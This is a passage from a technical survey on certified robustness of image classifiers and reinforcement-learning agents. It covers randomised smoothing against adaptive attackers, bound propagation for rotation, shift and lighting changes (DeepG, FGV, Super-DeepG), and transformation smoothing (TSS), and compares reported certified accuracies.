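A Pong attacker can therefore save its budget for the moments when the ball approaches the paddle.

The attacker can also adapt, which breaks the standard proof for randomised smoothing. A classifier's attacker chooses a perturbation before the model draws its noise, so the noisy inputs with and without the attack follow two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their centres. Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on this. It would also work for an agent if the attacker fixed all its perturbations in advance, because the noise of a whole episode could count as one long vector.

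An adaptive attacker can watch the agent's first action, learn something about the noise in the first observation, and use that to choose the second perturbation. For example, it could shift the second observation up if the first noise value was positive and down if it was negative. The noise and perturbations from the two steps together then no longer form a Gaussian with a single centre.

The standard proof finds the worst case using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Among all events with a given probability without the attack, the lemma identifies the one that is least probable under the attack. This event consists of the outcomes with the lowest ratio of likelihood under the attack to likelihood without it. Kumar and colleagues prove an adaptive version of the lemma in three steps.

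1. An attacker gains nothing from random choices. Some fixed choice is always at least as damaging as the random one.
2. Using the whole budget never makes the worst case milder, so the proof can assume that the attacker uses all of it.
3. Take the last two steps at which the attacker acts. Once everything before them has happened, the remaining noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, so only the total size of the two perturbations matters. A single perturbation of that size at the earlier step gives the same worst-case probability.

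Repeating the third step moves the whole budget back to the first observation. The attacker has seen no noise at that point, so the standard proof applies. Using the whole budget there is the worst case over all games and agents with the same probability of success without an attack, but it may not be the most damaging attack in a particular game.

The resulting theorem covers any outcome of an episode, such as winning or reaching a certain score. If the outcome has probability at least p without an attack, then with any attack inside the budget its probability is at least

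Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

| Probability without attack | B/σ = 0.5 | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The theorem requires independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, an episode of finite length, and a valid lower bound on p for the noisy agent. Applying it doesn't require knowing the network or the environment's rules, and the environment doesn't have to be a Markov process. When an agent uses several recent frames, the attacker may alter each frame only when it first appears, because the attacker has no access to the agent's memory.

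Kumar and colleagues get a lower bound on the expected return by applying the probability bound at every possible threshold. If the return is never negative, its expected value is the area under the curve of P(return > x), so replacing each point on the curve with its lower bound gives a lower bound on the area. They estimated the probabilities from 10,000 episodes per environment, at 95% confidence. For the game Freeway, at about 1.4 seconds per episode, this takes nearly four hours, which is practical in simulation but hardly on a real robot.

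"Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car with continuous acceleration, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In the Atari games, the agent's previous action is occasionally repeated at random, because otherwise an agent could become perfectly robust by memorising a winning sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. On cartpole and one-point Pong, the certified lower bound on the smoothed agent's return was higher than the return an undefended agent achieved under attack.

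The method's floor was too low to be useful on full games of Pong, which have at least 21 points, whereas a one-point game takes about 100 steps. The proof has to cover games in which one early perturbation damages every later reward. In Pong, however, each point depends only loosely on the previous ones, so a real attacker has to use part of its budget on every point. The budget needed to lower the average score over n points by a given amount grows with √n, but the amount of noise that the agent can tolerate doesn't.

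The single budget also makes comparison with CARRL difficult. In the cartpole experiment described above, the attacker moved four coordinates by 0.075 at every step. These changes have an L_2 norm of 0.15 per step, or about 2.1 over 200 steps. At σ = 0.8, the largest noise that Kumar and colleagues tried on cartpole, B/σ would be 2.65, and the guaranteed lower bound for an outcome with 99% probability without an attack would be only 37%.

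A smoothed agent may do much better than its certified lower bound. Kumar and colleagues attacked smoothed agents and did far less damage than the certificate allows, but they could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attacks were weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack partly because the agent acts on a single noise sample, which the attacker doesn't know when choosing the perturbation.

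### Other norms and attitudes to risk

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) uses optimisation to compute a lower bound on the mean return. An attack changes the probabilities of the possible episodes, and its budget limits how far the new distribution can be from the old one, as measured by an f-divergence. ReCePS minimises the expected return over all distributions within this distance. Some of these distributions could not result from any attack, but including them can only lower the minimum, so the bound remains valid. The dual form of the problem is convex and has just two unknowns. ReCePS finds them from 1,000 simulated episodes, then uses 10,000 more to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

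Under L_2 budgets, Mu and colleagues' method guaranteed higher returns than policy smoothing, especially on Freeway, although the difference shrank as the noise grew. On cartpole, each budget took 0.016 seconds to compute, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing. Mu and colleagues also found that CROP's statistical bound on the return was much weaker than the bounds from either method, and noted that CROP does not cover adaptive attackers.

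The higher floors are surprising, because Kumar and colleagues proved their bound tight by constructing a one-step game that reaches it exactly. If the return in such a game falls steadily as the first noisy coordinate rises, a single shift lowers the probability of exceeding each threshold to that threshold's bound. So with unlimited episodes, no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns could do better. If both methods are valid, the gain must come from how they handle a limited sample.

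The floor can depend heavily on how sampling error is bounded. Kumar and colleagues use one inequality that bounds the whole distribution of returns at once. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, it subtracts 0.016 from every estimated probability, so even an outcome that occurred in every episode counts as p = 0.984. At B/σ = 2, the floor for that outcome is 0.55. A confidence bound for that outcome alone would give a floor of 0.91 from the same episodes.

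ReCePS also covers two other norms, but neither brings it much closer to the structured changes in this report. One is an L_1 budget on the observations. Any perturbation with an L_1 norm of at most ε also has an L_2 norm of at most ε, so policy smoothing with B = ε already covers it. The other is an L_0 limit on the number of actions that the attacker replaces, so it applies to the agent's output rather than its observations, unlike the L_0 limits used for images, which usually restrict the number of altered pixels.

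Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to agents whose users care about bad episodes as well as the average. They replace the mean of the return R with (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where β is negative and a more negative β means more risk aversion. When β is close to zero, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Suppose one agent always earns 8, while another earns 10 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. The second agent has the higher mean, 9, but at β = −0.6 it scores 3.8 on the new measure, while the first still scores 8.

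The experiments covered Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), cartpole and a machine that wears out and needs repair. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified floor, even when that floor applied to the ordinary mean. In Lunar Lander, the floor rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. One possible reason, based on the repair task, is that a cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a moderate error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too cautious, however, loses reward through many unnecessary repairs.

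Li and colleagues report the largest gains at large budgets, where the evidence for better resistance to attack is weaker. In Lunar Lander, the budgets ran up to 1, which is 20 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.05. At a budget of 0.3, even if an outcome has a probability of 0.9997 without an attack, the policy-smoothing lower bound on its probability under attack is below 1%. At larger budgets, any valid lower bound on the return must be close to the worst return the agent can get, so the gains there may reflect an improvement in the agent's worst runs.

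Both papers simplify the calculation by letting the attacker alter only the first observation. This is valid for L_1 and L_2 budgets because the adaptive lemma shows that spreading the attack over later steps cannot produce a worse case. Li and colleagues state their general problem for any L_p norm with finite p, but the simplification would fail for p above 2, because spreading such a budget over many steps allows a larger total L_2 change than using it all on one observation. Their experiments use only L_1 and L_2.

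### Can an L_2 budget cover a structured change?

The certified lower bounds on the return all use a norm to measure the attack. In principle, a large enough L_2 budget covers any change to an image, including a movement. Moving the white line in the earlier example by one pixel, in just one frame of an episode, has an L_2 size of about 13, with black as 0 and white as 1.

If all 10,000 test episodes succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on p is 0.9997, and the certified probability of success exceeds one half only if B/σ is below 3.43. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of about 3.8 at every pixel, almost four times the difference between black and white, and the agent would have to succeed in nearly every episode despite this noise. If the line were out of place in 100 frames, the budget and the noise would both have to be ten times larger.

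CARRL avoids this problem in Pong by using the ball's position, but its certificate covers only one decision at a time. None of these methods certifies a lower bound on the return under a structured perturbation set.

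## How can bounds on each pixel certify a network against rotation, shift and lighting?

Bound propagation can certify an image classifier against rotation, shifts and lighting changes if it starts from bounds on each pixel of the altered image. Computing those bounds is the difficult part, because rotating an image by a few degrees changes every pixel by a different amount. The first general methods date from 2019 and needed minutes per image in some tests. Newer ones take a few seconds or less on small images. Reinforcement-learning agents can use the same kind of bounds in training.

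*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) uses the kind of geometric transformation defined earlier, which traces each new pixel back to a point in the original image and interpolates a value there. The new value at position (u, v) is α · I(T⁻¹(u, v)) + β, where α is a contrast factor, β is a brightness offset, and T is a spatial map such as a rotation, shift, scaling or shear (a sideways slant). The function I averages the four original pixels around the point, giving nearer pixels larger weights. The transformation parameters are α, β and the numbers that fix T, such as an angle or a pair of shifts. The perturbation set contains one image for every combination of parameters within stated limits, such as all angles from −10° to 10°.

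### Why separate intervals are loose

If the white line in the earlier example moves right by a fraction d of a pixel, interpolation gives its old column the value 1 − d and the next column the value d. For d between 0 and 0.5, the left pixel in each row lies between 0.5 and 1 and the right one between 0 and 0.5, but their sum is always 1.

Separate intervals do not preserve this link. They allow the left pixel to take its value for d = 0.5 while the right pixel takes its value for d = 0, so the sum can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose a network's margin is this sum minus 0.8. The true margin is always 0.2, but the lower bound from the intervals is −0.3, so it cannot certify the prediction.

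Bounds that are linear in d preserve the link between the pixels. In this example they are exact, and substituting 1 − d and d into the margin gives 0.2 for every d. For a real transformation, each pixel gets a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the transformation's parameters. The verifier works back through the network to a linear function of the pixels, as CROWN does, and then replaces each pixel with one of its bounds, just as it did with each neuron. This leaves a linear function of a few parameters, whose minimum lies at a corner of the parameter range.

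The same approach helps with brightness. In the earlier example, where the score has as many weights of +1 as of −1, every pixel is now its old value plus the same β, so the β terms cancel and the bound correctly gives no change in the score.

### The transformation as extra layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) puts the transformation in front of the network as extra layers. Its tool, Semantify-NN, treats the transformation parameters as the input and the original image as a constant, so an ordinary L_p verifier can bound the combined network over a small ball of parameter values.

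For a contrast change c and a brightness change b, the extra layer computes z = (1 + c)x + b for each pixel x and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The clipped value equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so a small ReLU network can compute it. Hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, also fits into one ReLU layer, because the red, green and blue values are piecewise linear functions of the hue.

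The table gives average certified amounts for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the smallest change that a grid search found to fool the network, so no valid certificate can exceed it. Lightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change | Interval for each pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers with splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
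| Lightness | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Rotation | – | 0.008° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

For colour, the certificates come close to the limit. Rotation is harder because an original pixel's influence on a given new pixel is strong within a narrow range of angles and zero at most others, and straight lines fit such a curve badly. The figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Mohapatra and colleagues checked only whether the change could produce one randomly chosen wrong class for each of 200 images, whereas a full certificate has to rule out every wrong class.

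### Splitting the parameter range

Even perfect linear bounds cannot certify a wide range of angles in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier uses one set of linear bounds to certify a group of images, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. For example, averaging the picture of the white line with a copy shifted 10 pixels to the right gives two half-bright lines. The average of two rotated pictures can belong to a different class from the originals, and then no network that classifies all three correctly can be certified this way.

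Splitting the parameter range into pieces and certifying each piece separately tightens the bounds. In the two-pixel example, intervals over a piece of width w bound the sum between 1 − w and 1 + w, so three equal pieces are enough to prove the margin positive. The pieces cover the whole range, unlike a grid of test values. However, the number of pieces multiplies with each additional parameter, and the verifier normally has to run once per piece.

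Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that rotation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would need about 40,000 pieces. To reduce the computation, they compute each neuron's range separately for many small pieces, merge these ranges, and build a single set of linear bounds from them. The rotation certificate of 10.65° in the table used 100 such pieces within every half degree. The verifier can try every whole-pixel shift, as CARRL did in Pong, so these shifts need no bounds.

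### Fitting lines to the whole transformation

Bounding each operation in turn loses some precision every time. DeepG, the method of Balunović and colleagues, fits the lines directly to the final pixel value. It finds each pixel's lower line in three steps, and the upper line in the same way.

1. It samples some parameter values and computes the pixel at each. A linear program then finds the line that stays at or below all the samples with the smallest average gap. Between samples, this line may still be too high.
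2. It bounds how far the line rises above the true curve. This excess cannot change faster than some maximum slope, so its value at the middle of an interval, plus the slope times half the interval's width, is an upper bound over the interval. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest bound until that bound is within a small tolerance of the largest excess found.
3. It lowers the line by this amount, which makes it sound.

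Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit turns by an angle φ between 0 and 0.79 radians (45°). At φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last samples. This line isn't yet a valid lower bound, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel can exceed 1. The second step finds that the line exceeds the pixel's value by at most 0.10, and lowering it by that amount gives the sound bound 0.97 − 0.90φ.

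For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, compared with 14% for linear bounds on each operation. For scaling by up to 4%, DeepG certified 75%, compared with 23% for the linear bounds. Interval bounds certified no images in either case.

Training mattered just as much. On MNIST, with shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 12% of images for an ordinary network and 46.5% for one trained on randomly shifted images. Adversarial training against L_∞ noise reached only 20.2% by itself, but 77% when combined with random shifts, probably because the gap between the two lines acts like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify. For the network trained both ways, an attack with 100 random shifts succeeded on 1% of images, which leaves about 22% with neither a certificate nor a known failure.

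DeepG's published percentages cover only the images that the network classifies correctly. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of these images, which gives a certified accuracy of 65% over all images. On a residual network with 312,000 neurons, it certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images for rotations of up to 2°. Fitting the lines took 25 seconds per image on average, and verification then took almost nine minutes.

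### Tighter bounds or more pieces

A pixel's curve often has a bend that one line cannot follow. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two lines for each bound. At every parameter value, the lower bound is the higher of its two lines, and the upper bound is the lower of its two. Sampling and correction work much as in DeepG. A slower but more exact verifier, based on mixed-integer programming, then handles the whole parameter range in one call.

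On a convolutional network for MNIST, with rotations of up to 10° and no splitting, adding the second line raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% in a sample of 50. Each image took 17 minutes on average. The improvement nearly disappears when the range is already split, because a short piece of the curve is almost straight. For combined rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues report 54.2% for DeepG, 65.0% for single lines with their verifier and 66.0% for double lines, so nearly all of the gain over DeepG came from the verifier.

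*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) returned to plain intervals and made up for their looseness with speed and training. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so the paper's verifier, FGV, computes them once for each piece of the range and reuses them for every image. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero ones.

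This is fast enough to use during training. The method, certified geometric training (CGT), picks a random transformation and a narrow interval of parameters around it for each small batch of training images. The loss combines the network's error on the transformed images with its error at the worst outputs the interval bounds allow. Over many training steps, these narrow intervals cover the whole range.

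On MNIST, with combined changes of up to 5% in scale, 5° in angle, 5% in contrast and 0.01 in brightness, CGT and FGV reached a certified accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 34% for DeepG on a network without certified training. On CIFAR-10, the results ranged from clearly better than DeepG's to about the same. For rotation of up to 2° and shear of up to 2%, certified accuracy was 51%, compared with 39% for DeepG. For a mixture of very small changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, it was 42.3%, compared with 43% for DeepG.

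Yang, Laurel and colleagues also certified a network against all rotations of up to 2°. The network predicts a steering angle from a road image, which is closer to an agent's task.

| Training | Average error | Average worst-case error, certified | Width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random rotations | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The bounds for the ordinary network allowed any steering angle, even though its training included rotated images. The bounds for the CGT network limited the angle to a range about 5° wide and took 0.11 seconds per image. Such bounds suit continuous actions, where exactly the same output cannot be guaranteed. They do not establish where the car ends up, which requires a proof about the whole control loop. Bounds like DeepG's could be one step in that proof.

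FGV depends heavily on CGT. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) ran FGV on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, which was not trained with CGT. For rotations of up to 10°, FGV certified 23% of images with either one million or ten million pieces. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds should keep improving as the pieces shrink, so rounding errors may explain the plateau. The paper's own method, Super-DeepG, certified 65% with 20 pieces.

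Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's lines but computes them without a step-by-step search. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up. The method therefore uses a formula to find the best slope through each sample, then keeps the best line. For the correction, it divides the range into equal cells and bounds the excess in all of them at once. A graphics processor can do this for every pixel in parallel.

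The following results are for rotation. Those for DeepG, the piecewise-linear method and Super-DeepG come from 100 test images, while those for CGT and FGV come from full test sets of 10,000. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller photographs.

| Test | Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | DeepG, pieces of 6° | 86% | 48 s |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Piecewise-linear bounds, pieces of 6° | 91% | 28 s |
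| MNIST, up to 30° | CGT and FGV | 94.2% | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Super-DeepG, pieces of 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | DeepG, pieces of 1° | 65% | 2,390 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | CGT and FGV | 63.2% | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | Super-DeepG, pieces of 1° | 65% | 1.9 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, up to 5° | CGT and FGV | 17.4% | 1.0 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, up to 5° | Super-DeepG | 18% | 3.7 s |

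On MNIST, the network's ordinary accuracy on those images is also 98%, so Super-DeepG certified every image that the network classifies correctly. With pieces of 6°, it certified only 86%, fewer than the piecewise-linear bounds did. Using many pieces that each take little compute thus worked better than using a few with tight bounds, as the result about averages of images would suggest.

The speed comparisons are less reliable than the accuracies. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report that Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster than DeepG, but they ran DeepG on an old processor without a graphics card. Yang, Laurel and colleagues reached the same 65% on CIFAR-10 in 78 seconds per image, while the table lists 2,390 seconds. Super-DeepG is about 40 times faster than the 78-second result.

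Certification remains difficult for larger photographs. The CGT network for Tiny ImageNet classified only 32.2% of unrotated images correctly, so its certified accuracy could not exceed that figure. Smoothing with random transformations scales further, but both groups consider its probabilistic guarantee inadequate for safety-critical uses.

Blur, which caused the most failures in the robot tests described earlier, can be easier to bound than rotation. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Suppose each pixel is (1 − t) times its sharp value plus t times its fully blurred value, where t is the blur strength. This is linear in t, so the lower and upper lines coincide. The possible images form a line segment, which is convex, so the only looseness left is in the bounds on the network itself. The same holds for motion blur or any other fixed filter. If the parameter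 is instead the width of a Gaussian blur, the weights do not change linearly with it, and the pixels again need fitted bounds.

### Using the bounds to train an agent

RADIAL, one of the training methods that Korkmaz tested, brings output bounds into reinforcement learning. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, minimise a weighted sum of the usual training loss and an adversarial loss. For a Q-network, they compute the adversarial loss from interval bounds on the Q-values over an L_∞ ball. If the agent took action a, each action y with a lower Q-value adds

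D · max(0, U(y) − L(a) + D/2),

where D is Q(a) − Q(y), U(y) is the upper bound for y and L(a) is the lower bound for a. The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, with a safety margin of D/2. The first factor makes an overlap count for more when the mistake would cost more.

The robot in the earlier example could go straight, with a Q-value of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.2, or turn, with a Q-value of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.8. If the robot goes straight, D is 0.2 and the loss is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.14. If turning instead had a Q-value of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.2, the two ranges would only touch. The loss would still be higher, at 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.32, because turning by mistake would be much worse.

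For continuous actions, RADIAL instead minimises an upper bound on the usual loss under any perturbation in the ball. This raises the guaranteed minimum probability density of actions that turned out well and lowers the highest possible density of those that turned out badly.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" for such training because the training gives no certificate for observations the agent has not yet seen. To evaluate a finished agent, they compute at every step which actions a perturbation might cause, make the agent take the one its network rates lowest, and add up the reward. This follows a single path, whereas a full search might need millions. The sum estimates the worst-case return but is not a certified lower bound on it, since the action rated lowest at one step may not lead to the worst episode.

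The paper also states that RADIAL can be "easily extended" to rotations and to changes in colour or brightness. Weng and Daniel, who co-wrote it, had worked on Semantify-NN. But the RADIAL paper's experiments focus on L_∞ balls, so they are not evidence for this claim. Korkmaz's tests show that the extension would have to be part of the training, because a one-pixel diagonal shift ruined the performance of a RADIAL agent trained in the standard way.

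The mathematics carries over because RADIAL needs only a lower and an upper bound on each Q-value, and FGV's pixel intervals can provide these for a rotation as well as for an L_p ball. The steering result is also encouraging, because that network's loss has the same two parts and it outputs an action. However, it learned from recorded images with known correct angles, while a Q-network learns from targets that depend on its own changing estimates. The steering result therefore doesn't show whether training a Q-network with loose rotation bounds would remain stable.

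The number of cases multiplies if an attacker can alter each of the agent's four frames differently, as in CARRL's Pong test. If each frame has its own rotation angle, and the range of each angle is split into 100 pieces, there are 100 million combinations to check for a single decision.

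## How can random transformations certify a network against rotation, lighting and camera motion?

Randomised smoothing can certify a network against changes in lighting or focus if it randomises the transformation parameter instead of each pixel. For example, the model can take a vote over copies of the image with random brightness, and the certified radius is then measured as a change in brightness. This method works on full-size ImageNet photographs, whereas the pixel bounds described above have worked mainly on small images. Rotation and camera motion do not exactly meet the conditions of the proof, so methods for them also have to bound how far they deviate from those conditions.

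Given a classifier f and an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds the same random offset β to every pixel and returns the class that f gives most often over many draws of β. The offset is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If a change in the light has already added b to every pixel, f receives x + b + β. The sum b + β is still normally distributed with standard deviation σ, but its mean is b. Cohen and colleagues' proof covers this shift in the mean, here with one random number instead of one per pixel. If f returns the top class for x + β with probability at least p, g's answer stays the same for every b smaller in magnitude than σΦ⁻¹(p).

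With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the brightness radius is about 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. On an image of 84 by 84 pixels, an offset of that size has an L_2 norm of about 39. Pixel noise with the same σ and p also gives a radius of 0.47, but that radius is an L_2 distance, so it covers a uniform brightening of less than 0.006. Covering the full offset would require pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 17, and no classifier could still be right 99% of the time under that much noise. However, the brightness certificate covers only changes that are equal at every pixel, which excludes a shadow across half the image.

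### Two transformations must equal one

The model applies its random transformation to an image that has already been transformed, so the proof needs two transformations in a row to equal a single one from the same family. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proves the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) for every family in which applying γ and then β equals applying γ + β once. If the parameter can be negative, such a family must be reversible, because γ followed by −γ must restore the original image.

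Brightness changes meet this condition if pixels can take any value. If values are capped at 1, a pixel at 0.9 brightened by 0.3 becomes 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The model can add its own random offset without clipping, so the proof fails only if the original change pushes a pixel past black or white. If the brightest pixel is 0.9 and the camera clips, the certificate covers brightening by at most 0.1, even if its nominal radius is larger.

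Rotation fails because of interpolation, and a half-pixel shift shows the same problem. Moving the white line of the earlier example half a pixel to the right gives two columns of 0.5. Moving it back gives three columns of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of the original single column of 1. Over 84 rows, the L_2 distance between this image and the original is about 5.6.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extends the proof to "resolvable" transformations. Applying two of these in a row is still equivalent to applying one, but the combined parameter can be a more complicated function of the original two than their sum. For example, changing contrast and brightness together turns an image x into e^k(x + b). If the light changes the image by k and b, and the model then draws k′ and b′, the result is e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′). The contrast parameters add up, but the model's random brightness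 is multiplied by e^(−k), so the change in contrast affects the spread of the noise as well as its centre. TSS first lowers p to allow for the new spread, then applies the usual argument to the shift. A contrast factor of 0.82, for instance, lowers p from 0.99 to 0.965.

Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the square of the blur's width, since blurring with α and then with β equals blurring once with α + β. The parameter can't be negative, so TSS can draw it from an exponential distribution. The worst-case argument then gives a radius of m · ln(1/(2(1 − p))), where m is the mean of the distribution. With m = 10 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 39, or a blur with a standard deviation of about 6 pixels. Among the noise distributions tested at equal variance, exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius for blur on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

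Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, but they are strictly additive only if pixels that leave on one side return on the other, which doesn't happen in a camera. TSS treats them as additive when a mirror image of the picture's edge fills the empty strip. But moving the row 1, 2, 3 one place to the right then gives 1, 1, 2, and moving it back gives 1, 2, 2, so the 3 is lost. Checking every whole-pixel shift separately avoids the problem.

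### Covering all rotations with small balls

For rotation and scaling, TSS goes back to adding noise to the pixels. Rotating an image by two nearly equal angles gives two images that are close in L_2 distance, and TSS uses this to certify a whole range of angles in three steps.

1. It rotates the clean image to evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. It computes a certified L_2 radius around each rotated image with Gaussian pixel noise and keeps the smallest, R.
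3. It computes an upper bound M on the L_2 distance between any image in the range and the nearest sampled one. If M is below R, the balls cover every angle, and the prediction is certified.

The third step resembles DeepG's correction. TSS measures the squared distance at many finer angles within each gap and uses a maximum slope to bound how much that distance can rise between them. TSS doesn't need to run the network at the finer angles. On CIFAR-10, this step took less than 2 seconds per image with 556 main angles and 200 finer ones in each gap.

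Moving the white line by one pixel changes the image by 13 in L_2 norm, while pixel noise with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 gives a radius of only 1.16. A single ball of this radius covers movements of only up to 0.09 of a pixel in each direction, but the method can succeed by using 56 balls to cover all movements of up to 5 pixels to the left or right.

The table gives certified accuracies for TSS, each measured on 500 test images. An offset of 0.4 is 40% of the range from black to white.

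| Change | Range on CIFAR-10 | Certified | Range on ImageNet | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 87.0% | ±0.4 | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±0.4, ±40% | 82.4% | ±0.4, ±40% | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur (standard deviation) | up to 4 pixels | 63.6% | up to 6 pixels | 51.6% |
| Rotation | ±10° | 70.6% | – | – |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | ±30° | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | ±30% | 26.4% |
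| Rotation, brightness and an L_2 change of up to 0.05 | ±30°, ±0.2 | 55.2% | ±30°, ±0.2 | 26.6% |

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, TSS's 70.6% is slightly higher than the 65% that Super-DeepG certified on a different network. Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image and its proof has no failure probability, whereas TSS usually took up to 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 on ImageNet. TSS has a larger advantage for wide ranges and large photographs. At 30° on CIFAR-10, Li, Rimanic and colleagues measured 10.6% for the original DeepG with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

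Parameter noise lowers accuracy much less than pixel noise does. On ImageNet, the undefended network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 72.2% for the network smoothed over brightness and contrast and 46.2% for the one smoothed with pixel noise to certify against rotation. Reducing the pixel noise to σ = 0.25 raised the last figure to 55.6% but cut the certified accuracy for rotation from 30.4% to 9.8%.

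This loss can cancel the practical benefit. Under the strongest attacks tested in the paper on ImageNet, the defence against brightness changes raised accuracy from 18.4% to 70.4%. The defence against rotation raised it only from 37.0% to 37.8%, and the defence against scaling lowered it from 49.8% to 36.4%. For rotation and scaling, the user gains a proof but little or no extra resistance to known attacks.

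The L_2 ball in the table's last row is meant for attackers who don't perform the rotation exactly. It is too small to cover the difference between a computed rotation and a camera's picture. Just rounding a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph to 256 levels per colour causes an L_2 error of about 0.44, almost nine times the ball's radius.

### Certifying the image that arrives

A deployed system, such as an agent, receives only the altered image. A certificate for the L_p ball around that image, like CARRL's, also covers the original, and the same is true for unclipped brightness changes. A certificate for rotations of the received image doesn't cover the original because, as Fischer and colleagues point out, rotating the received image back doesn't restore the original. DeepG and TSS certify rotations of a clean test image. Averaging their certificates over a test set gives an estimate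 of how often the model will withstand rotation, but guarantees nothing about a new image that may already be rotated.

The guarantee for blur also depends on which image is available, because the random transformations can add blur but not remove it. In the example with m = 10 and p = 0.99, a certificate computed on the sharp image covers added blur up to a parameter of 39. A certificate computed on the blurred image guarantees that the sharp original would have received the same class only if the blur parameter was below m · ln(2p), or about 6.8.

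Fischer and colleagues certify rotation with two layers of noise. The outer layer rotates the image by random angles and takes a vote. The inner layer adds pixel noise to each rotated image, so that L_2 changes of up to size E don't alter the inner classifier's prediction. Interpolation error makes rotating an image twice differ from rotating it once by the combined angle. If this difference is at most E, except with probability ρ over the random angles, it can change at most a share ρ of the votes. The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p − ρ), in degrees. With σ = 30°, p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.001, it is about 38°.

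E is hard to find without the original image. For each pixel of the original, the method computes an interval containing all values consistent with the received image and the permitted angles. It does this by inverting the interpolation. Each received pixel is a weighted average of four original pixels, so its value limits each of the four, and the method combines the limits from all received pixels. It then bounds the rotation error over every original that fits these intervals. Splitting the range of angles helps because the method can discard some pieces as inconsistent with the received image.

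On MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 10°, the smoothed model classified 82% correctly, and the method proved for 81% that the original image had the same class. This took about 25 seconds per image. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the method certified 59%, taking about 34 seconds per image. The pixel intervals can be wide, and the paper lists this loss of precision as a limitation.

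A less strict version estimates E from clean images. For rotations of up to 30°, it certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images and 16% of ImageNet images, compared with 63.6% and 30.4% for TSS. Fischer and colleagues issued the 22% and 16% figures as corrections after finding a bug in their conference paper's code. The 16% figure holds only against randomly chosen angles, because finding the worst angle took too much computation for images of that size.

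Both layers of noise need samples, and the sample counts multiply. With 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies at each angle, the MNIST test required two million runs of the network per image. An agent that makes several decisions per second could not do this with a large network.

### Transformations without a formula

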